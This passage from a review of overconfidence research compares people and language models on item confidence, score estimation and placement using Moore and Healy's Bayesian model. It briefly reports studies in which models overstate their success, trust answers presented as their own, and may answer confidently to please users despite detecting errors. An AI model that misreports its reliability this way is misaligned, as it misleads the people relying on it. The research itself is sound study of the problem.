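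Unlike the models, the people also had a reason to state their confidence honestly. Sun and colleagues picked one question and drew a random number from 0 to 100. When the number was below a participant's stated confidence, she won a bonus if her answer was right. Otherwise, she won it with a probability equal to the number. Suppose she thinks she has a 70% chance of being right but claims 90%. If the number is 80, she wins only if her answer is right, which she thinks has a 70% chance. If she had said 70%, she would have had an 80% chance of winning. Understating her confidence can also lower her chance of winning, and neither kind of misreporting can raise it.

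Sun and colleagues limited the main comparison to participants who gave confidence of at least 50% on more than half of their questions, which excluded 43 of the 588. This rule makes sense for yes-or-no questions, where anyone who is less than 50% sure of "yes" should answer "no". Including the 43 would have lowered people's average confidence by about 1.5 points and left accuracy almost unchanged, so the exclusion did not create the result.

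The study is good evidence that people were less overconfident than the models of 2024 on this kind of problem. It is weaker evidence about Moore's study, because the models are out of date and a *Family Feud* question tests something quite different from chains of facts. The people and the models were unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their average confidence on each question. Matching the two groups on overall accuracy therefore does not mean they found the same questions difficult.

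### Who appears to have given the answer

Training is one likely source of models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, compares six openly available models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, this training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but ECE by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7 points to ECE. Michael and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that the training will reward a confident tone if the people who rate a model's answers prefer one.

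Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then changed only who appeared to have given the answer. In one version, the answer stood in the conversation as the model's own reply. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the answer. They asked for confidence in three ways, and each time the models were more confident in the answer that appeared to be their own:

- by 16 points, when the researchers read off the probability the model gave to the word "true"
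- by 18 points, when the model stated a percentage
- by 27 points, when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high"

GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The direction is a little surprising because chatbots have a reputation for agreeing with their users.

For every question, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three-quarters of these answers were wrong, and many were ones the model would not have picked. Appearing to have given an answer was enough to raise the model's confidence in it.

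They recommend showing a model its answer as if it came from the user, which made the models better calibrated. This works by lowering confidence, so it should help only where confidence is too high. It could worsen calibration in a model that is already underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in *ConfidenceBench*. Moore's results could also depend on whether a model estimated its score in the same conversation in which it answered or saw its answers in a new message. The model may be more confident in the first case, and Moore has not said which he used.

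### What item confidence cannot separate

All the results so far share a limitation that Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, identified in research on people. By their count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, and roughly three-quarters of those used item confidence.

One of the study's examples is a quiz question about whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. If a player answers "liqueur" with 95% confidence but is right on only 75% of such questions, the 20-point gap is both overestimation and overprecision, and no analysis of the data can separate the two.

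To tell two errors apart, a researcher needs a task on which a person can make one without the other. For instance, a person should be able to be too sure that they did badly. A question with two options doesn't allow this, because a player who is too sure that "precious stone" is wrong is also too sure that "liqueur" is right.

Moore and Healy therefore ask about the score on a whole quiz. The spring paper's student was sure she had failed an exam that she passed. Suppose the exam had ten questions and a pass mark of five, and she expected a score of three and was certain it was no higher than four, but she scored six.

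- Her estimate minus her score is 3 − 6 = −3, so she underestimated her score by three.
- She gave herself no chance at all of passing, and she passed. She was too certain of her estimate.

Her item confidence would not have revealed the second error. Asked about each answer separately, she might have said 30% every time. She was right 60% of the time, so a researcher would have recorded 30 points of underconfidence. The researcher could not have worked out from those figures that she had ruled out passing, because if the answers were independent, ten chances of 30% would give her a 15% chance of reaching the pass mark. To find that out, the researcher would have had to ask about her score directly.

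One exam cannot prove overprecision, because even well-calibrated estimates made with 99% confidence are wrong one time in a hundred. Researchers need many such estimates and a way to record how likely someone thinks each possible score is, such as a belief distribution.

The 9-point gap in Michael and colleagues' study and the 26-point gap for GPT-4o in Sun and colleagues' study are therefore mixtures. They show that the models' confidence was too high, but we can't use them to predict whether a model will overestimate its score on *Family Feud* questions or how certain it will be of that estimate.

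### What people do with a model's confidence

Even so, chatbot users see item confidence and respond to it. In a study described by UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of models' answers, and that wording that conveys uncertainty helps them judge it better. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that, in every language tested, people were more willing to rely on an answer that began with a strong expression of certainty than on one that began with a weak expression.

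In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues measured how a model's help affected people's own confidence. The 1,161 participants answered ten of the yes-or-no questions and could then revise their answers. One group received no help, another saw a model's answer, and a third saw the answer and the model's stated confidence.

| What participants saw | Right, before → after | Confidence, before → after | Overconfidence, before → after |
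|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 65% → 65% | 68% → 69% | 3 → 4 points |
| The model's answer | 63% → 69% | 67% → 78% | 4 → 9 points |
| The answer and its confidence | 62% → 70% | 69% → 85% | 6 → 15 points |

The advice made people more accurate, but it raised their confidence by more than their accuracy. Adding the model's confidence to the advice made them still more confident but not significantly more accurate. The effect was concentrated among people who had been unsure of their first answer.

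When the model's confidence was 90% or lower, its advice did not improve accuracy, but people's overconfidence still rose by 13 to 16 points. Participants had no way of knowing that a figure such as 85%, which sounds high to a person, signaled uncertainty when it came from these models.

Advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so following its advice could not count as sensible reliance on a good source.

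In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The other four experiments had similar results, including one in which participants saw the AI's advice without asking for it. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for people with AI.

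Only one of the five experiments measured confidence. Without AI or payment for accuracy, participants' average confidence was 29.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, and they answered 28% of the questions correctly. With AI, their confidence was 75.9 and they answered 10% correctly. The confidence ratings were not probabilities, and questions that people declined to answer counted as not correct, so these figures are only a rough guide to calibration, though the change is very large.

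Financial incentives helped a little. Participants who gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one consulted the AI less often and got more questions right than participants who had the AI but no such incentive. In two of the three experiments with payments, they also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without the AI. Because Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that the model would get wrong, their results show how people react to bad advice but provide little evidence of how often ordinary users receive it.

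These experiments are also relevant to the human results in Moore's comparison. If his participants worked online and unsupervised, some of them could have asked a chatbot what most people would say. Their answers and confidence would then partly reflect the chatbot's, and the study would understate any difference between people and models.

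## Overestimation of one's own score

Researchers measure overestimation on the score for a whole test:

overestimation = estimated score − actual score

A negative result means underestimation.

The estimate can be a single number or the mean of a belief distribution. Suppose a player thinks she has a 50% chance of scoring 6, a 30% chance of scoring 7 and a 20% chance of scoring 8. Her estimated score is (0.5 × 6) + (0.3 × 7) + (0.2 × 8) = 6.7, so if she scored 6, she overestimated by 0.7.

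It matters whether players estimate their scores before or after a quiz. A prediction can be too high because the quiz was harder than the player could have known, and psychologists would usually call that optimism. Moore's respondents had already answered the questions, so they had evidence of how they had done. A player who still overestimates her score at that point is misjudging something that has already happened.

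High confidence can also be justified. A player who estimates nine and scores nine gets zero on this measure, however confident she sounds. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, defines overestimation as a self-assessment above what is objectively justified. The measure used here differs slightly because it compares the estimate with the actual score, not with what the player had reason to believe. A player can reason faultlessly from incomplete information and still overestimate her score. According to Moore and Healy, this should happen regularly on hard tests.

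### Why a reasonable person overestimates on hard tests

Their model splits a person's score, X, into two parts:

X = S + L

S is the average score of everyone who takes the quiz, so an easy quiz has a high S. L is this person's skill or luck relative to the others. Before the quiz, she expects S to be around some value m and L to be zero, because she has no reason to think herself better or worse than other people. The variances vS and vL measure how unsure she is about S and L.

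After the quiz she still doesn't know her score, but she has a feeling about how it went. The model treats this feeling as a noisy signal, Y:

Y = X + E

The error E averages zero and has variance vE. If all these quantities follow bell curves, Bayes's rule makes her best estimate a weighted average of what she expected and what she felt:

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × Y, where w = vE / (vS + vL + vE)

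The weight w is the share of the signal's total variance that comes from error. If her feeling is perfectly accurate, vE and w are both zero, and she should ignore her original expectation. The less accurate her feeling is, the closer w gets to 1 and the more she should rely on that expectation.

(Moore and Healy's paper prints vL + vE at the top of the fraction. That is the correct weight for estimating S, the ease of the quiz, from the same signal. It cannot be correct for her own score, because it would leave some weight on her prior expectation even when the signal was perfect, and they say that in this case the estimate should equal the score. The slip doesn't affect their predictions, which require only that the estimate fall between the expectation and the signal.)

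Suppose she expects 5 out of 10, with vS = 4, vL = 2 and vE = 2. Then w = 2/8, or one quarter. Her signal equals her true score on average, so:

- With a true score of 1, her average estimate is (¼ × 5) + (¾ × 1) = 2, an overestimate of 1.
- With a true score of 9, it is (¼ × 5) + (¾ × 9) = 8, an underestimate of 1.

This is the hard–easy effect, and it arises here without vanity or faulty reasoning. A quiz taker who feels she got everything right should suspect that she missed a few questions that were trickier than they looked. A researcher who knows her true score can predict which way her estimates will be off, but the quiz taker can't make better ones without knowing the score herself.

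In the model, two groups that reason equally well could still differ in measured overestimation. If vE were 6 instead of 2, w would rise to one half, and a true score of 1 would produce an average estimate of 3. A group with a poorer sense of how it did will therefore overestimate more on a hard test and underestimate more on an easy one. Groups could also differ because of their prior expectations. With w at one quarter, a group that expected 7 would give estimates half a point higher than a group that expected 5, whatever the true score.

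*Family Feud* players probably have a noisy signal of their own scores, because a player remembers her answers but has little evidence of whether 100 strangers agreed with them. If so, the difficulty of Moore's questions could have a large effect on his results.

### The experiment with 18 quizzes

Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes in a laboratory, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics, including science, films and sport.

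The students used on-screen sliders to give a probability to each possible score from 0 to 10, once before seeing a quiz and again after taking it. They also estimated another participant's score, which the researchers needed to measure overplacement. They saw the answers and marked their own work only after making these estimates.

The students could earn up to $25 for ranking well on a quiz and up to $2 for each set of probabilities. The payment for a set was:

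1 + 2p − (the sum of the squares of all 11 probabilities)

Here p is the probability the student had given to the score that occurred. Under this rule, students earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. A student who thinks 6 and 7 are equally likely can give each 50% and collect $1.50 if either occurs. Putting everything on 6 would earn her $2 or nothing, an average of $1. She could have cheated by answering every question wrong and predicting zero, but she would have earned only $4 and lost her chance at the $25. Students scored 0 or 1 on just 11 of the 492 easy quizzes, so few can have tried this.

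The table combines these results with the students' expectations before each quiz, which come from Moore and Healy's *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a shorter report on the same experiment.

| Quizzes | Expected beforehand | Estimated afterwards | Actual score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.16 | 8.64 | 8.86 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.30 | 5.93 | 5.92 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 5.63 | 1.50 | 0.71 | +0.79 |

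Before taking a quiz, the students overestimated their scores by almost five points on the hard quizzes and underestimated them by almost four on the easy ones, because they couldn't tell which kind was coming. Taking the quiz removed most of the error. As the model predicts, their estimates moved towards the true scores but stopped short of them, by 16% on the hard quizzes and 6% on the easy ones.

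Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information about easy questions. Someone who can name the capital of the United States knows she is right, but a person guessing the best-selling album of all time (the Eagles' *Their Greatest Hits*, according to the researchers' answer key) may have no idea whether the guess is correct.

Averaged over all three difficulty levels, the students overestimated their scores by only about 0.2 of a question. They believed they had done twice as well as they had on the hard quizzes but underestimated their scores on the easy ones, so a study using only hard or only easy quizzes would have reached a different conclusion.

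Two further results support the model. Among students with the same actual score, those who expected one point more beforehand gave estimates 0.08 points higher afterwards, so prior expectations had a small but detectable influence. Students who were less certain of their scores also made larger errors in the directions the model predicts, overestimating more on hard quizzes and underestimating more on easy ones.

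Overestimation on hard quizzes fell from 1.15 points in the first three rounds to 0.63 in the last three, but the researchers found no statistically significant trend with practice. They had expected none, because people who already make the best use of their information have little room to improve.

Grieco and Hogarth later tested the same hypothesis in four experiments and found that it successfully predicted how people estimate their own scores.

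### Other explanations of the hard–easy effect

Some psychologists attribute overconfidence to the choice of questions. Experimenters like tricky questions, on which the obvious answer is wrong, so people who rely on rules of thumb that usually work look overconfident. Overconfidence tends to shrink when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar subject. Moore and Healy accept this finding and argue that their model explains it, since a random draw will include easy questions and people are better at telling whether they are right about familiar things.

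This explanation could apply to models as well as people, because it concerns the questions rather than the respondent's mind. The open geometry problems that Khaitan and colleagues gave to ChatGPT are an extreme case, since they included only problems that the model had rated highly. Both of Moore's groups could look overconfident if he picked survey questions with surprising answers, while picking questions that one group had answered wrongly in a trial run could make only that group look overconfident.

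Random error is another possible explanation for the overestimation. If people had no prior expectations and misjudged their scores by random amounts, a student who scored zero could only overestimate, because no estimate can be lower than zero. The students averaged 0.71 on the hard quizzes, so some of their overestimation probably arose this way. Random error on its own doesn't explain why students who expected higher scores beforehand also gave higher estimates afterwards. It could also affect a model, whose estimates vary from run to run.

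People may also overestimate their scores because they like to think well of themselves. Moore and Healy accept that such motives exist but leave them out of their model, and they point out that self-flattery cannot explain why people underestimate their scores on easy tests. In *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, Logg, Haran and Moore found that motivation inflated people's views of themselves only under limited conditions, though their experiments were about how people compare themselves with others.

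A language model has no obvious self-esteem to protect, but training could have a similar effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes two possibilities. A model may fail to detect that its answer is wrong, or it may detect this in some sense and still answer confidently because its training rewarded pleasing the user.

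Models state more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own, which is the closest thing to self-flattery in the evidence so far. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that the effect also appeared outside multiple-choice tests. On maths word problems, a small version of Llama 3.1 stated about 30 points more confidence in an answer when it appeared to be the model's own. *Family Feud* players supply their own answers, so the effect could raise a model's estimate of its score.

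### People and chatbots judging their own scores

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues compared people recruited online with free versions of popular chatbots in five studies between November 2023 and March 2025. Both groups did the same tasks, rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total scores.

The first two studies asked for predictions of American football results and of nine Academy Award winners.

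| Task | Respondent | Right | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 60.6% | 58.7% |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| | Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| Oscars (out of 9) | People | 3.65 | 4.29 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.20 | 5.83 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6.13 | 6.13 |

These estimates were about events that had not yet happened, so they are closer to optimism than to a misjudgement of past performance. Each chatbot did the football task only nine or ten times and the Oscars task 15 times, too few to detect small differences.

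The other three studies are more like Moore's. In one, respondents guessed what 20 rough sketches depicted, as in the game Pictionary. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions whose answers were hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in 2024. In the last, they answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, written from unpublished data. After a few practice questions, respondents predicted their scores, did the task without feedback, and then estimated their scores again. People earned a small bonus for accurate estimates. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each study, and each chatbot did the sketches 30 times and the other two tasks 100 times.

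| Task | Respondent | Predicted | Actual score | Estimated afterwards | Overestimation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 | +0.49 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 | +3.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 | +13.47 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 | −1.83 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 | +3.40 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 | +6.65 |
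| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 | −1.10 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 | +0.53 |
| University (30) | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 | +1.27 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 | +6.62 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 | +3.56 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 | +0.98 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 | +3.38 |

In nine of the ten comparisons in this table, the chatbot's figure in the last column is higher than people's. The exception is Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the university questions.

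On the trivia questions, the typical person's estimate of their own score was 3.72 questions too high or too low, and the typical ChatGPT-4o run's estimate was off by 3.42. People's overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out in the average, whereas ChatGPT-4o nearly always overestimated. When Cash and colleagues compared the size of the errors regardless of direction, the chatbots were more accurate than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally accurate in four and less accurate in seven.

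The university's press release, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, said that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations after doing a task, but the paper's figures are more mixed. Claude Haiku's estimates became more accurate after both the trivia and the university questions, and Claude Sonnet's did after the trivia. People's estimates improved on the sketches and, less clearly, on the university questions. They did not improve on the trivia, where people's final estimates were below the 11 correct answers they could have got by tossing a coin.

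People lowered their estimates after all three tasks. Every chatbot except Claude Haiku raised its estimate every time, though ChatGPT-4o's barely changed on two of the tasks. Lowering an estimate improves accuracy when the first estimate was too high but reduces it when the first estimate was about right. Similarly, Claude Sonnet raised its estimate by about one question both times, which made it more accurate on the trivia but too high on the university questions. A more accurate estimate after a task therefore does not by itself show that the respondent learned anything from doing it.

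Gemini's overestimation on the sketches is harder to justify. It recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, yet raised its estimate from 10 to 14. In Moore and Healy's model, a reasonable judge whose signal was right on average would have lowered its estimate to between 1 and 10. Random error is also a poor explanation, because the estimates clustered around 14. The signal must have been biased upwards, as if producing an answer were evidence that it was right.

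On the Psychonomic Society's podcast *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Cash and Oppenheimer suggest as an explanation that chatbots lack a feeling of ease or difficulty. A person who has just finished a task can remember having no idea about one question and finding another simple.

The confidence ratings for single answers partly support them. Cash and colleagues used a measure called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a respondent who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.79 on the sketches but only 0.50 on the trivia, where they had no useful feeling to draw on, which may be why their estimates didn't improve. But Gemini scored 0.74 on the sketches, which suggests that it had some information about which guesses were good and did not use it when estimating the total, although that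 score rests on very few right answers.

All these chatbots are now out of date. A model also tends to give similar answers each time, so repeated runs are not like separate people. A hundred runs of ChatGPT-4o provide a precise picture of that model's behavior but much less information about models in general.

### Asking before or after the answers

Most of the chatbots gave higher estimates after a task than before it, so a comparison with people could depend on when the estimate is requested. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Moore and Healy's format. The researchers gave three models ten science questions at a time, ranging from high school to expert level. In one version, the model answered the questions and estimated its score in the same reply. In the other, it read the questions and estimated how many it could get right,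 and the researchers asked for the answers separately.

Claude 3 Sonnet got about a quarter of the expert-level physics questions right in both versions. Its expected calibration error was 65 points when it answered and estimated together, and 17 points when it only estimated. Most of the 65 points must have been overestimation, since a model that is right about a quarter of the time can underestimate its accuracy by at most about 25 points.

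On college biology, where the model got about 90% right, separating the two steps raised its error from 8 points to 17. The method seems to lower estimates generally, which helps only when they are too high. Xu and colleagues also found that the models' estimates varied less with difficulty than people's had in Moore and Healy's experiment, although the people had answered different questions. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models that took a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest tasks, but their other difficulty ratings had little to do with how often they succeeded.

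Models also overestimate their success on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. Some agents succeeded 22% of the time but predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though the difference was not always significant. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs produced the best calibration.

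In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of a software task. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident during the task, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the work.

### What models do with evidence about themselves

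Moore and Healy's students learned their score after every quiz. To see what models do with feedback, Barkan and colleagues offered them a series of nine coding jobs, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. The model could decline a job, but if it accepted, it learned the result before the next offer.

After nine job offers, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half the jobs, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions. The models' choices were roughly sensible given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came from overestimating their chances of success.

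*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compares models' estimates with what a weighted average would have given them. In the study, 26 openly available models that can process images predicted their own accuracy on several kinds of visual question, some after being shown a record of their earlier answers. The table shows the prediction errors in percentage points.

| Earlier answers of each kind | Model's prediction, answers unmarked | Model's prediction, answers marked | Share correct in the record | Weighted average |
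|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.8 | 20.6 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 15.5 | 16.3 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 18.8 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 5.8 |

Without any record, the models' predictions were off by 22.0 points. The calculation in the last column follows the same logic as Moore and Healy's formula. It starts from the average accuracy of other models and moves closer to the model's own record as that record gets longer. It beat the models' predictions every time. With 15 marked answers, the models would have done better even by predicting the share they had already got right.

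The unmarked column is closest to Moore's task, in which respondents presumably estimated their scores without knowing which answers were correct. A model's prediction improved by only about 3 points when it was shown 15 of its own unmarked answers of each kind.

People might have an advantage in estimating their own scores, because they have access to their own thoughts and memories, and there is little sign that models have anything comparable. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models tried to predict their own rates of behaviour in a range of tests. When they had a record of their past behaviour, their predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the other models' rates from the same records, with a correlation of 0.28. A similar check in Moore's study would have a second model read the first one's *Family Feud* answers and estimate its score. If the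 second model's estimate were just as accurate, the first model's estimate would probably reflect only the text in front of it.

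## Overplacement relative to others

A player who believes she did better than other people may be right, and a correct belief isn't overconfidence. Moore and Healy therefore take the difference she believes in and subtract the real one:

overplacement = (own estimated score − others' estimated score) − (own actual score − others' actual score)

Suppose a player thinks she got 8 out of 10 and another player got 5. If she is right about both scores, her overplacement is (8 − 5) − (8 − 5) = 0. If both players really scored 6, it is (8 − 5) − (6 − 6) = 3.

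Subtracting her error about the other player's score from her error about her own gives the same figure. In the second case, she overestimated her own score by 2 and underestimated the other player's by 1, so her overplacement is 2 − (−1) = 3. A player who estimates her own score correctly can therefore still overplace herself by underestimating other players' scores.

### Why people misplace themselves on hard and easy tests

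Moore and Healy's model of how people estimate their own scores also covers their estimates of other people's. A player knows nothing about another player's skill or luck, L, so her best guess at his score is her best guess at S, the average for the quiz. Her feeling about how she did, Y, is a poorer guide to S than to her own score, because a good feeling could come from her own skill as well as from an easy quiz. She should therefore stay closer to m, the score she expected beforehand:

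estimate for others = u × m + (1 − u) × Y, where u = (vL + vE) / (vS + vL + vE)

The variances have the same meaning as before. With the same figures (m = 5, vS = 4, vL = 2, vE = 2), u is 4/8, or one half. The weight on her prior expectation was only one quarter when she estimated her own score.

| True score | Average estimate of own score | Average estimate of others' scores | Difference she believes in |
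|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

On a quiz so hard that everyone scores about 1, the real difference between players averages zero, so the typical player underplaces herself by one point. On a quiz where everyone scores about 9, she overplaces herself by one point. Overestimation shows the opposite pattern, positive on hard quizzes and negative on easy ones.

Subtracting one estimate from the other shows what determines the size of the error:

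believed difference = vL / (vS + vL + vE) × (Y − m)

A player with a poor sense of how she did has a large vE, which makes this difference smaller. If vE rises from 2 to 6, a player who scored 1 places herself only 0.67 points below others, although she now overestimates her own score by 2 points instead of 1. If she knows she scored 1, she doesn't overestimate her score at all, but she places herself 1.33 points below others. *Family Feud* players probably have a poor sense of their own scores, so under this model a hard set of questions should produce a lot of overestimation and fairly little underplacement.

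These predictions are averages over everyone who takes a test, and they can be badly wrong for an individual player. Suppose the quiz was of ordinary difficulty, the others averaged 5, and one player scored 1. She still believes she is one point worse than the others, but she is four points worse, so she has overplaced herself by 3. A player who scored 9 on the same quiz has underplaced herself by 3, even though both players reasoned correctly from what they knew.

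### Placement in the 18-quiz experiment

Moore and Healy's students estimated the score of a randomly selected previous participant. The researchers chose a random person instead of the average participant because an average varies much less than an individual's score, so using an average would have changed how spread out the students' beliefs should be.

The table gives the students' errors after taking each quiz. The middle column follows from the other two.

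| Quizzes | Overestimation of own score | Overestimation of the other person's score | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.22 | −0.70 | +0.48 |
| Medium | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Hard | +0.79 | +2.15 | −1.36 |

The signs match the model's predictions. Before the quizzes, the students expected the same score, 5.36 on average, for themselves and for the other person, so they did not start out thinking they were better. On hard quizzes, they misplaced themselves mainly because they overestimated the other person's score by about two correct answers.

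Students' prior expectations also mattered more when they estimated the other person's score than when they estimated their own. With actual scores and quiz difficulty held constant, each extra point a student had expected beforehand went with an estimate 0.28 points higher afterwards for the other person and 0.08 points higher for the student.

Practice made little difference. The students learned the other person's score after every quiz, yet they underplaced themselves on hard quizzes by 1.46 points in the first three rounds and 1.39 in the last three.

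Quizzes with more overestimation had less overplacement, with a correlation of −0.64 across the 18 quizzes. Within a single quiz the correlation was positive, at 0.29, because a student who overestimates her own score raises both measures. One of Moore's groups could therefore overestimate more and overplace less than another only because the questions were harder for it.

Difficulty may also explain why overplacement is often thought to be universal. The best-known findings concern fairly easy things, such as driving or getting along with people. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people rated themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. In another, students estimated, on average, that they had only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

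### How most people can reasonably think they are above average

Much of the research on overplacement asked people to rank themselves and counted how many claimed to be in the top half, without comparing their estimates with scores. Benoît and Dubra (2007) argued in *Overconfidence?* that there is nothing wrong with a majority of people rating themselves above the median, although only half can be in the top half and a larger share therefore seems to prove that some are wrong.

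The two economists later worked with Moore on the question. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, illustrate the argument with drivers who don't know how good they are. A third of them are poor drivers, a third are average and a third are good. With 900 drivers, one year might look like this:

| Skill | Drivers | Chance of an accident | Drivers without an accident |
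|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 300 | 80% | 60 |
| Average | 300 | 40% | 180 |
| Good | 300 | 0% | 300 |

At the end of the year, 540 of the 900 drivers (60%) have had no accident. Since 300 of those 540 are good drivers, each of the 540 has a 56% chance of being in the best third. Each should also estimate their own risk of an accident at 22%, compared with 40% for the whole population. All 540 are therefore right to rate themselves better than average, given what they know.

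The other 360 drivers should put their own risk at 67%. So 60% of drivers think they are 18 points safer than average, and 40% think they are 27 points more dangerous. These differences cancel out, so Moore and Healy's formula would give an average overplacement of zero. The formula avoids the problem with counting how many people claim to be above average, because it includes how much better or worse they think they are.

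Counts can still reveal an error if people say how sure they are. Suppose 70% of a population believed they had at least a 50% chance of being in the top 30%. If those beliefs were accurate, at least 35% of people would end up in the top 30%, which is impossible. In general, if a share *x* of people think their probability of being in the top share *y* is at least *q*, their beliefs can all be reasonable only if *x* × *q* is at most *y*.

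In a well-known 1981 survey, 82.5% of American drivers placed themselves in the top 30% for skill. If they meant that they had at least an even chance of being there, some were overplacing themselves, because those chances would imply that about 41% of drivers or more (0.825 × 0.5) were in the top 30%. But it is unclear from the survey what they meant.

### Two experiments with money at stake

Benoît and colleagues ran two experiments at Carnegie Mellon University to see whether reasonable inference could explain the results. In the first, 129 people saw sample questions from an easy test of maths and logic. Before taking it, they chose between two chances to win $10, a bet on their own placement or a draw from a bag of poker chips with known odds. The last column applies a stricter check. If people think they have at least a 50% chance of placing in the top 30%, at least half of them should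 do so.

| Bet on own placement | Odds from the bag | Chose own placement | Most that reasonable people could | Of those, placed there (minimum if reasonable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 74% | 100% | not reported |
| Top 30% | 50% | 52% | 60% | 33% (50%) |
| Top half | 60% | 64% | 83% | 55% (60%) |

The shares of people who bet on themselves were all within the limits, including the 74% in the first row, which would once have counted as proof of overplacement. The evidence of error is that only 33% of those who bet on reaching the top 30% did. A reasonable population would produce a result that low less than 1% of the time. The shortfall in the last row could easily be chance.

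In the second experiment, 74 students took a five-question practice quiz and then stated their chance of finishing in the top half on a 20-question quiz. The bonus rule, like the one in Sun and colleagues' study, rewarded honest probabilities. The students' stated chances averaged 67.2%. The average should have been 50%, or a little under 52% after rounding, because half of the students would finish in the top half.

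The error was concentrated among students with middling practice scores:

| Practice score | Students | Average stated chance of top half | Finished in top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

On average, students with perfect practice scores judged their prospects accurately. Those who had missed one or two questions were almost as optimistic, but their optimism was much less justified.

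There are two main reasons to doubt the conclusion. People may enjoy betting on themselves, and in the second experiment a student who overstated her chances by 30 points lost less than 54 cents on average. The calculations also assume that people understood how hard the test was. If they didn't realise that everyone would find it easy, even careful reasoners would overplace themselves under Moore and Healy's model. However, half of the people in the first experiment saw a chart of other people's scores before betting, and it made no difference to their bets.

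In an early version of their paper, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) reported a single experiment and could not reject the hypothesis that people were perfectly rational. But in the published article (2015), they conclude that people overplaced themselves on easy quizzes by more than a rational population that cared only about money would. Both experiments asked for predictions, whereas the respondents in Moore's October study made their estimates after the task.

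### Who the "others" are for a model

It's unclear from Moore's public abstract whether a model's "others" were people, other models or other runs of the same model, and the result depends on which. Suppose a model gets 7 of 10 *Family Feud* questions right, but estimates its own score at 8 and the score of "others" at 6. The averages in the table are invented.

| Who counts as "others" | Their average score | Overplacement |
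|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 5 | (8 − 6) − (7 − 5) = 0 |
| Other models | 8 | (8 − 6) − (7 − 8) = 3 |
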